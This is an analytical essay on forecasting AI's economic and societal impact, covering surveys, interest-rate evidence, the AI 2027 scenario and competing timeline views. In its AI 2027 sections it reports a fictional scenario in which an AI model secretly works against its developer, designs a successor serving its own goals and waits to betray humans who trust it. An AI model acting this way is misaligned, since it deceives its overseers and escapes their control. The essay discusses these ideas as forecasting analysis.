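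The survey also displayed historical growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Many respondents assumed slower progress in robotics than the rapid scenario described. The medians alone don't show how uncertain the economists were. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist's 80% interval runs from 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full distributions for that scenario, they found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050, which would be unprecedented in the modern American economy.

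### Why abundance and extinction should both raise interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

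The argument concerns real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A simple formula comes from comparing a dollar spent today with a dollar saved for a year at the real rate r:

1. People are impatient, so a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar now. Call this yearly discount ρ.
2. There is a chance δ that they die before they can spend it.
3. If their consumption grows by g, they need an extra dollar less than they do today. Its value to them falls by about γg, where γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value.
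4. Saving is just worthwhile when interest makes up for all three, so **r = ρ + δ + γg**.

Suppose ρ is 1%, δ is zero and γ is 1. If people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 1 + 2 = 3%. If they come to expect 5%, the rate rises to 6%. It would also be 6% if they still expected growth of 2% but saw a 3% chance each year that AI would kill everyone, which compounds to 53% over 25 years. Nobody could tell from the interest rate alone whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction.

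Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that causes either extinction or growth above 30% a year. With γ = 1, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 31%. To test whether growth and real rates move together, they used inflation-adjusted government bonds and long-range economic forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, but these periods overlap, so they contain few independent cases. Some earlier studies, most of which had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

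The theory has exceptions. If people care mainly about how much they have compared with their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer doesn't reduce their wish to save. New products could also keep people saving. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life in 2050 has good reason to save, however rich she expects to be. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. These exceptions don't apply to the risk of extinction, which should still raise rates.

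### How much a calm bond market can rule out

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post in early 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over that period or investors were badly wrong.

However, the worked example assumes that faster growth starts at once and that everyone is sure of it. Investors who see only a chance of transformation would move rates much less. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Suppose there is a chance p that AI will either kill everyone before then or make people so rich that money no longer matters to them. In either case the payment is worthless, so investors will pay only 1 − p times as much for the bond. Its yearly yield then rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30. Less extreme growth would leave the payment with some value and raise the yield by less.

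| Chance of extinction or limitless wealth within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors did not consider such outcomes nearly certain. But they were weak evidence against a 25% chance, because government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move long-term rates by a percentage point. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and share prices to argue that investors give transformative AGI a low probability. In this simple model, it would be hard to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance using rates.

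### Bond yields around AI model releases

Looking at how rates change when news about AI arrives avoids some of this difficulty. For *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and compared the results with those for thousands of sets of random dates from the same years.

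Bond yields fell around the AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether forecasters on Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI after each release. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the other 13.

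Thirty releases is a small sample, and the strength of the evidence depends on which releases are included and how long a window is used. For all releases, after allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time in a window of 15 days on each side, but 13% of the time in the 30-day window. The evidence is stronger for the 17 good-news releases, where the figures are 0.7% and 4%. The good-news result mostly held when Andrews and Farboodi left out individual releases or controlled for other economic news. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 share index nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, showed a clear reaction.

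Taken literally, the simple theory gives strange results. With γ = 2, an average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, which is twice as large because the formula multiplies growth by γ. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. Investors would have to believe either that better AI greatly reduces growth or that it has removed a very large danger they saw in 2022.

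In the first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi accepted some mix of these two readings. The current version adds explanations in which good news about AI lowers rates without lowering expected growth:

- The gains from AI may go to shareholders, while people who live on wages fear for their jobs and save more in safe bonds.
- Rich households save a larger share of what they earn, so if AI makes them richer, more money goes looking for somewhere safe.
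- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour this explanation, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners control, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that it matters who will receive the profits, though the evidence comes from even fewer releases of each kind.

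The investment firm PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, concludes that AI may push rates down over the medium term even as it raises growth in the longer run. If so, low rates no longer suggest that investors expect AI to have little effect, and the argument of Chow and colleagues is much weaker. The bond study is decent evidence that investors connect AI with the future of the whole economy, but it doesn't show whether they expect that future to be better or worse.

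### Why investors may not act on what they believe

Few traders can bet on the world of 2055. A fund manager who is sure that AI will raise interest rates in the 2040s can bet against long-term bonds now, but if rates fall for three years first, her clients will probably withdraw their money. She could still profit early if other investors came to agree with her, since a 30-year bond with a single payment at maturity loses about 26% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. But her profit would then depend on when other investors change their minds rather than on when AI transforms the economy.

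Bets on catastrophe are even harder to make, because no one would survive to collect the winnings. Someone who expects extinction in 2040 can gain from being right only by borrowing and spending more before then. Banks limit how much she can borrow, and she has to repay the loan if she is wrong. A small group of very worried people therefore can't move interest rates much.

Rates also respond to inflation, central banks, government deficits and the number of people saving for retirement. Andrews and Farboodi can partly deal with this, because unrelated news should average out over many releases. Averaging doesn't help anyone who wants to estimate the chance of transformative AI from the level of rates on a particular day.

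### What investment in AI implies

Technology companies have made a much larger and more visible bet on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $448 billion in capital in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Karger and colleagues. Some of that was unrelated to AI, but data centres and chips made up a large part. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents about a hypothetical "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend 0.4% of national output a year, or about $120 billion. The five companies' total capital investment in 2025 was nearly four times that amount.

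As a rough estimate, if the equipment lasts five years and the companies want a return of 10% a year, each year's purchases have to earn about $118 billion a year after running costs. With five years of purchases in use at once, the total is about $590 billion a year, or 2% of US output. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a yearly rate of only about $100 billion, before costs, so the companies expect AI to grow a great deal. But a technology as important as the internet could earn $590 billion a year. The companies are therefore betting that AI will reach level 8, and they could earn their return without it reaching level 9.

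Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that technology companies' spending, together with industry forecasts, implies that investors expect high economic growth, though with large uncertainty. Companies may also invest because they fear falling behind a competitor, even if they doubt that the industry as a whole will earn its money back.

The valuations of AI companies are ambiguous for a similar reason. Leaving aside how long investors have to wait, they might value a company at $1 trillion because they are fairly sure it will be worth that much, or because they see a 10% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. Chow and colleagues add that faster growth could even lower share prices. It would raise future profits but also interest rates, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

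Low bond yields can be consistent with heavy spending on data centres. A pension fund that buys a bond to pay retirees in 2055 is making a different bet from a company that expects to replace its chips within five years. AI could also make a few companies extremely profitable while the economy grows by 3% a year, roughly the rate the economists in the survey expect.

### Outcomes worse than a recession

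Even if every economist in the survey thought AI had a 5% chance of killing most people by 2050, their median growth forecasts would hardly change, because a median depends on the middle of the distribution and the catastrophe is at one end.

Share prices have the same weakness. A 5% chance of extinction would lower an AI company's value by about 5%, no more than a disappointing earnings report might. The company's owners would also bear only a tiny part of the harm from a disaster, so its share price can be high even if its products are very dangerous.

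Comparing different investments also doesn't show whether investors fear extinction. When investors fear a recession, they demand more interest from companies than from the government, because companies are more likely to default. But extinction would make every investment worthless. If one bond costs $100 and another $50, a 20% chance of extinction before they pay out lowers the prices to $80 and $40, so the first still costs twice as much as the second.

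Fears of different catastrophes can move the general level of interest rates in opposite directions. Fear of extinction should raise rates. A disaster that made most people poor but left the government able to pay its debts would make safe bonds more valuable, so fear of it should lower rates. An investor who feared both a war fought with AI weapons and the end of humanity might therefore pay the same price for a bond as one who feared neither.

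## Why outcomes between ordinary and epochal are hard to specify

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave level 9 on Silver's scale more than twice the probability of level 10 by 2040. But thezvi writes that he has trouble picturing how AI could reach level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards.

He reasoned that AI as important as agriculture would have to be substantially more capable than the models of 2024, which he thought could reach about 8.5 with steady refinement. AI that capable would probably be smarter than people, or able to help build something that was. In his view, anything smarter than people would decide the future of the planet, which would make it a 10.

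This works for AI that reaches level 9 through general ability. Nuclear weapons reached that level through a single ability, and they can't design better weapons. AI might do the same if it were mediocre at most things but good enough at virology to make a terrible new weapon possible. thezvi comes close to describing this case himself. He thinks a world in which AI stalls at level 8 would probably go well, and his one worry is a "highly disruptive technology with no available defenses". By Silver's reasoning about nuclear weapons, that technology would put AI at level 9.

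Outcomes between ordinary and epochal are possible in principle, but hardly anyone has described them in detail, whereas the views on either side are well developed.

### A story that ends at level 10

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It aims for predictive accuracy and draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The story is set in 2027 because Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that was the most likely single year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were later.

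| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's AI | Speed of its progress on algorithms, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agents help with coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any person | 50 times |

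In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, intensifying an existing arms race. That autumn, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. China is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve its own interests instead of OpenBrain's. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people plausibly have any chance of controlling their own future, though they are very optimistic at the time. A year later, new factories are making a million robots a month. The blog post *On different worldviews* describes the outcome as human extinction.

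*AI 2027* has a second, more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises as its race ending. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer at MIRI considers only the race ending realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

AI does pass through level 9 in this story, but only for about five months. In July 2027 the US government believes that terrorists who got hold of a small version of Agent-3 would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. By Silver's reasoning, that makes AI a 9 from July, and it reaches 10 by December. *AI 2027* says the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, so level 9 could last anywhere from one month to about two years.

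### A view that ends lower on the scale

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also came out in April 2025, is an argument about causes and contains no comparable story. Their later guide to AI as Normal Technology divides the path from a new ability to its effect on society into four stages: developers improve a model, they build products around it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can take decades. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

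Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, conclude that self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because the main obstacles are outside the system and a better technical design can't remove them. The *AI 2027* team has asked them to describe 2035 or 2045. They decline, saying that trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been just as futile.

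They do make some testable predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. An AI system won a Metaculus season in September 2026, which is some evidence against this prediction, but one win on a mixture of questions doesn't refute it.

The word "normal" makes Narayanan and Kapoor's view sound more modest than it is. They compare AI to electricity and expect it could eventually automate most cognitive work, as the Industrial Revolution did most physical work. The Industrial Revolution is one of the level 9 examples in the institute's question to its panel. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore already be describing a middle outcome, though without dates or details, and they suggest that readers who want a middle ground may find it in their essay.

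### How the story has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, finds that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events *AI 2027* sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power would move that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

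Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted gain to 85%. The writers also rated progress well behind their prediction for how much AI speeds up research, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025.

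The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so AI Futures Project averages by category to keep them from dominating. A plain median of all the predictions gives 84%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was slightly ahead of the forecasting model behind the story, but two thirds as fast as in the graph published with it. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained a mistake.

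Revenue has so far come much closer than AI time horizons to the story's predictions for the end of 2026. In the story, the leading company's annual revenue rate is $55 billion by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so at least one of them was at $50 billion or more. The model also implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so reaching three weeks by December would take 5.3 doublings, or one every six weeks, about three times as fast as the recent trend.

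None of this tests the intelligence explosion, the part of the story that makes AI a 10. The writers say their forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends, and that later forecasts are much less certain because of AI's effect on its own development. Someone who rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion could have extended the same trends and received the same grade.

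### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, but they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published afterward in Asterisk, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers.

The three *AI 2027* writers agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will be at least as important as the internet, which puts it at level 8 or above. They also agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Both camps say that if such systems arrived and spread within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI,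 while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both camps predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction already looks doubtful. If mathematicians confirm even some of the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026, it will be hard to defend, at least for mathematics.

The statement barely covers outcomes in the middle because it treats strong AGI as the line between normal technology and a radical break. A footnote softens this by adding that the *AI 2027* writers think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if systems match top humans at most jobs long before they match them at nearly all. The period between those two points would be a middle outcome, but the footnote doesn't describe it.

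Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise between the camps risks becoming an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two views explain technology's effects on society very differently. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. This would be right if all the obstacles outside the AI system persisted or disappeared together. But hospitals answer to regulators, software companies mostly don't, and armies answer to governments that may fear losing a war. AI could transform warfare by 2040 and leave medicine largely unchanged. That outcome would not be inconsistent, but neither camp has described one like it.

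### How long the middle might last

If AI speeds up AI research enough that each advance comes faster than the last, AI may pass through level 9 so quickly that it is unlikely to be there on any given date. Suppose AI is certain to enter this middle level within the next 25 years, with every date equally likely. The chance that it is there at the end of 2051 is less than 2% if it stays for five months, as in *AI 2027*, and 40% if it stays for ten years.

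Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable, published relevant figures in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "point of no return" as the point when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
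| Time from AGI to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

These figures allow a rough estimate for the end of 2051. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, there is about a 20% chance of no AGI, a 35% chance of AGI without the point of no return, and a 45% chance of both. That assumption is doubtful, since a strong feedback loop would bring AGI sooner and also shorten the gap. If early AGI always went with a short gap, the chance of AGI without the point of no return would fall to about 25%.

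Even so, one of the people behind the best-known story of rapid transformation implicitly gives outcomes between ordinary and epochal a probability of between a quarter and a third. These outcomes are defined by who is in control, and in some of them AI might have had no more effect than the internet did.

Once AI does nearly all the work at a leading company, researchers could test for instability by holding the number of chips fixed and timing two successive software gains of equal size. If the second gain takes less time, outcomes between ordinary and epochal are unstable, at least until something other than software limits progress.

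### Why the middle resists description

Even a stable middle would be hard to specify, because an outcome's size has several dimensions that can change independently. AI could change how many people die, how much the world produces, which states are powerful, and whether people remain in control. For example, AI might triple output and harm nobody, or an AI-designed virus might kill 50 million people and the economy recover within a few years. Two people could agree on every fact about both outcomes and still disagree about which is the larger change. Asking forecasters to rank a few such pairs before they give any probabilities would show how much of their disagreement is about AI rather than about what counts as a larger change. The ends of the range mostly avoid this problem, because extinction is extreme on every dimension and a useful office tool is small on all of them.

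No common unit can settle such comparisons. When thezvi argued that the microwave oven matters more than the blockchain, he compared an AI model's $4.5 trillion estimate of the value of the time microwaves have saved with the $2 trillion market value of all cryptocurrencies. The first figure measures a benefit to users and the second measures what investors would pay. Any proposed unit should put both the printing press and nuclear weapons at level 9. Neither market value nor time saved does this, the latter because nuclear weapons don't save time.

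Forecasters also have very few earlier cases to work from. Silver thinks you can count the level 9 inventions "on one or two hands", and the five he names have little in common. All except nuclear weapons took generations or longer to change the world. A forecaster who had studied only the other four would have ruled out a level 9 technology that mattered within a month of its first test, as nuclear weapons did. The next one may differ just as much from all five.

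Thresholds that seem clear in advance tend to become harder to judge as they approach. Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether anyone has built it even afterwards. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the public accepts by late 2026 that AI is the next big thing but can't agree whether it is bigger than social media, smartphones or fire. One way to test a definition is to ask ten judges whether today's systems meet it. If they disagree with all the evidence for 2026 in front of them, judges applying the same definition in 2051 will probably disagree too.

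Finally, a middle outcome needs more explanation than an extreme one. "AI killed everyone" fully describes how things ended, but "AI became as important as nuclear weapons" also needs an explanation of why its effects went no further. That explanation might require five things to be true. For example, AI made a weapon that important possible, at least two states have it, nobody has used it, research slowed before AI could replace its builders, and no government attacked a rival's data centres. If each had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story would have a 33% chance.

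Eli Lifland describes the same trade-off for *AI 2027* in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is useful even if it is unlikely. His story has many conditions too, including a theft in a particular month and a 6–4 vote. A fair comparison of intermediate outcomes with ordinary and epochal ones would require writing scenarios for all of them in equal detail and counting the conditions in each.

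Most of the conditions for a middle outcome are also about people, which makes them harder to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change. Kokotajlo has conceded this.

### The case that middle outcomes are the likely ones

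All of this concerns how hard the middle is to describe. Several arguments suggest that it is nevertheless where AI will end up.

Every technology that Silver places at level 9 has stayed there. Agriculture and the printing press also had feedback loops, since more food supported more people and more books spread more ideas, but those loops took centuries. AI may be different because it could improve itself without waiting for people, which makes the precedent less reliable but still relevant.

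Slow adoption could have the same effect. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and his median estimate is that it will take ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them. He attributes almost all the chance of a longer delay to regulation. An Observer opinion piece (2026) guesses that the AI of 2026 has had only 10 to 15% of its eventual effect. If that is roughly right, AI could keep moving up the scale for years after the models stopped improving, with no danger of a runaway.

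Governments may also slow AI progress on purpose. The forum post *the future will be weirder than that* argues that no plausible future has both transformative AI and factory farms. It claims that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, or superintelligence fills the future with things like digital minds and self-replicating space probes. But a future in which progress slows could still turn out in many ways. If progress slowed in 2035, after AI had upset the military balance, the outcome would fall between ordinary and epochal.

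The main reply is that capable AI could get around the obstacles. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly. A company adopting computers has to hire technicians and security staff, whereas AGI could do that work itself. Alexander also expects AI to surpass human geniuses about four years after AGI, well before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not keep AI at level 9, because AI developed in a laboratory could still reach level 10.

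That objection is strong against relying on slow adoption alone, but weaker against the whole case, because a laboratory AI would still need factories to transform the world, and governments could still shut it down in the early years. Together, the arguments don't show that an outcome between ordinary and epochal is more likely than either extreme, but they do support giving it a substantial probability.

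### Moving the probability to the ends

A forecaster who can't imagine outcomes in the middle may leave them out without meaning to. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to level 8 or below, 25% to level 9 and 15% to level 10. She tries to write a story for each, can't find a convincing one for level 9, and drops that level from her forecast.

| | Level 8 or below | Level 9 | Level 10 | At least as large as nuclear weapons |
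|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest view | 60% | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Level 9 dropped, the rest scaled up | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Level 9 counted as ordinary | 85% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 9 counted as epochal | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

In these rows, the chance she gives to a change at least as large as nuclear weapons may fall by more than half, or the chance she gives to an epochal change may nearly triple, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. People who make opposite versions of this mistake will seem to disagree more than they really do.

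Her failure to find a story is some evidence against such outcomes, since outcomes that can't happen are hard to describe. But it is weak evidence if outcomes that do happen are also hard to describe in advance. As Asterisk notes, someone trying in 1990 to predict how the internet would change society would have missed entire categories of the change that followed.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for AI as they do for a war over Taiwan, by preparing for plausible, serious and demanding cases without first agreeing on the odds. They also warn against building plans around comfortable futures. Epochal stories can be comfortable in a way too, because a reader who thinks everything will be either fine or hopeless sees no reason to prepare.

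### Levels based on breadth

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone have made the most useful attempt so far to divide up this range, in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022). They consider only changes that are practically irreversible, and sort them by how much of life they affect and how extreme they are:

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one area, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons fit here.
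- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI changes them so deeply that the usual measures of human progress and well-being shift dramatically, as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

These levels separate breadth from depth, so nobody has to decide whether a bomb is "bigger" than a printing press. They also show that the nuclear benchmark is ambiguous. Silver rates nuclear weapons above electricity, 9 to 8, but electricity ranks higher on breadth. A forecaster who thinks that AI will "matter more than nuclear weapons" could therefore mean a change no more unusual than electricity.

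The levels have no numbers or dates attached, and it may take decades to see whether a change is irreversible, so the levels are better for explaining what a forecast is about than for scoring it.

### Three middle outcomes with tests

Scoring requires tests that someone could apply on a given day. Here are three attempts for the end of 2051.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| A new weapon of nuclear reach | A government has a weapon that depends on AI and could kill ten million people within a month, nobody has used it on that scale, and people remain in control of AI |
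| An economic transformation | World output per person, after inflation, is at least three times its 2026 level, and world output has never grown by more than 30% in a year |
| A ceiling set by treaty | For at least five years, the United States and China have kept to a treaty that limits the training of AI, with foreign inspectors in data centres |

The weapon test is the closest to the nuclear comparison, but it fails in this form. The government might keep the weapon secret, and experts might argue for years about whether its designers could have managed without AI. The condition about control is the biggest problem, because people can lose control without noticing. In *AI 2027*, by 2029 most people believe that their AI systems are safe, while the systems are waiting for a good moment to betray them. A judge in that world would record that people were in control, so the test can't be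 used to distinguish a middle outcome from the worst version of a 10.

A better, narrower test is whether a nuclear-armed state has signed an arms-control treaty about an AI-dependent weapon or publicly changed its nuclear doctrine because of one. Nuclear weapons would have passed an equivalent test within 25 years, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. This test still misses secret weapons, and it measures what officials believe about a weapon rather than what it can do.

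The economic test is easier to apply, because statistical offices publish the figures and nobody has to decide whether AGI exists. Tripling in 25 years takes growth of 4.5% a year. That is demanding, since the economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress. The 30% limit excludes the most explosive scenarios. But the test doesn't show whether AI caused the growth, it hardly counts free services, and it would have missed nuclear weapons completely.

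The treaty test works best because signatures, inspections and dates are all public. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one way such a world might come about, a plan for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The plan still ends in superintelligence, so a treaty signed in 2030 might sustain the middle outcome only until 2040, well before 2051. A treaty might also reflect governments' fear of AI rather than its impact, because they might limit a technology that would never have amounted to much. The outcome may also be unlikely. Alexander estimates that if the United States decided today to seek a pause and approached China, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed one.

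## How to state an uncertain forecast

A forecaster who has chosen a test for nuclear-scale change still has to say when she expects AI to meet it, and an honest range may cover most of a century. Newspapers and ministers usually want a single year, and much of the public argument about AI dates comes from reducing the range to one.

### The case for a broad forecast

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who studied the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, argues in Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. A broad timeline spreads the probability over many years.

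Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A timeline of 10 to 20 years is now considered long, though it was considered short before ChatGPT.

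Ord gives two reasons for making a forecast broad. First, smart and informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone who gives a narrow range of dates has to believe that hardly any of them see the matter more clearly than she does. If two equally good judges disagree, each should expect the other to be right half the time. Second, people known for short or long timelines often have broad forecasts themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a distribution for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot.

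Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is already doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. That would be at least a 9 on Silver's scale. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He doesn't give a probability for arrival by 2051, but a smooth curve through his points gives between 55% and 65%.

### What a single number hides

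Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, whom most people firmly associate with short timelines. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

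Each of the usual summaries of this forecast is accurate, and each leaves out something a listener would want to know.

| Summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Most likely in 2028" | There is a 73% chance that it comes later |
| "Even odds by 2030" | There is a 10% chance within about a year, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years |
| "Between 2027 and the 2050s" | Nearly two thirds of the probability falls before 2033, and a fifth falls outside the range |
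| "Probably in the next presidential term" | There is a 65% chance that it comes in some other term |

Ord thinks most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they can say the forecast was wrong, rather than as a median, as academics may hope. If Kokotajlo explained his whole curve to a clever official, she would probably conclude that he had no idea when it would happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers that a pretty good summary, and much better than "four years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five.

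Ord suspects that some disagreements about dates are only differences in emphasis. People who worry about AI say the world could change completely within a few years, because that would matter a great deal. More cautious people say the change will more likely take 10 or 20 years. Both statements are correct under Ord's distribution.

A written scenario has a similar problem, because the writer has to choose one event at a time. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told AXRP that a story made only of the most likely event in each month would be too normal. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, the most likely version of every month contains no surprise, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such events. Adding more makes a story easier to mock, because each particular one is very unlikely.

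### How 2027 became a prediction

The title *AI 2027* gives a year but no probability. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's same-day announcement on Astral Codex Ten, disclosed the change. It explained that the story was still set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast.

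Few readers understood that 2027 was the mode of the *AI 2027* team's forecast, the single year they thought most likely for AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword to say this, and to say that they didn't know when anyone would build AGI.

Two months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of disaster. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of a Guardian report, the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent ran a similar story. Both articles also quoted Kokotajlo saying that his timelines were already longer than 2027 when he published, which contradicts the claim that he had moved from 2027 to the 2030s.

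In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), Lifland corrected errors in articles about his team's forecasts. Some of the articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some compared an old mode with a new median, which makes a forecast seem to move even if nobody has changed their mind. They also mistook the dates on the team's new website for Kokotajlo's view, when the default settings were Lifland's. The team wrote to every publication, and the only one that answered denied that its article was wrong.

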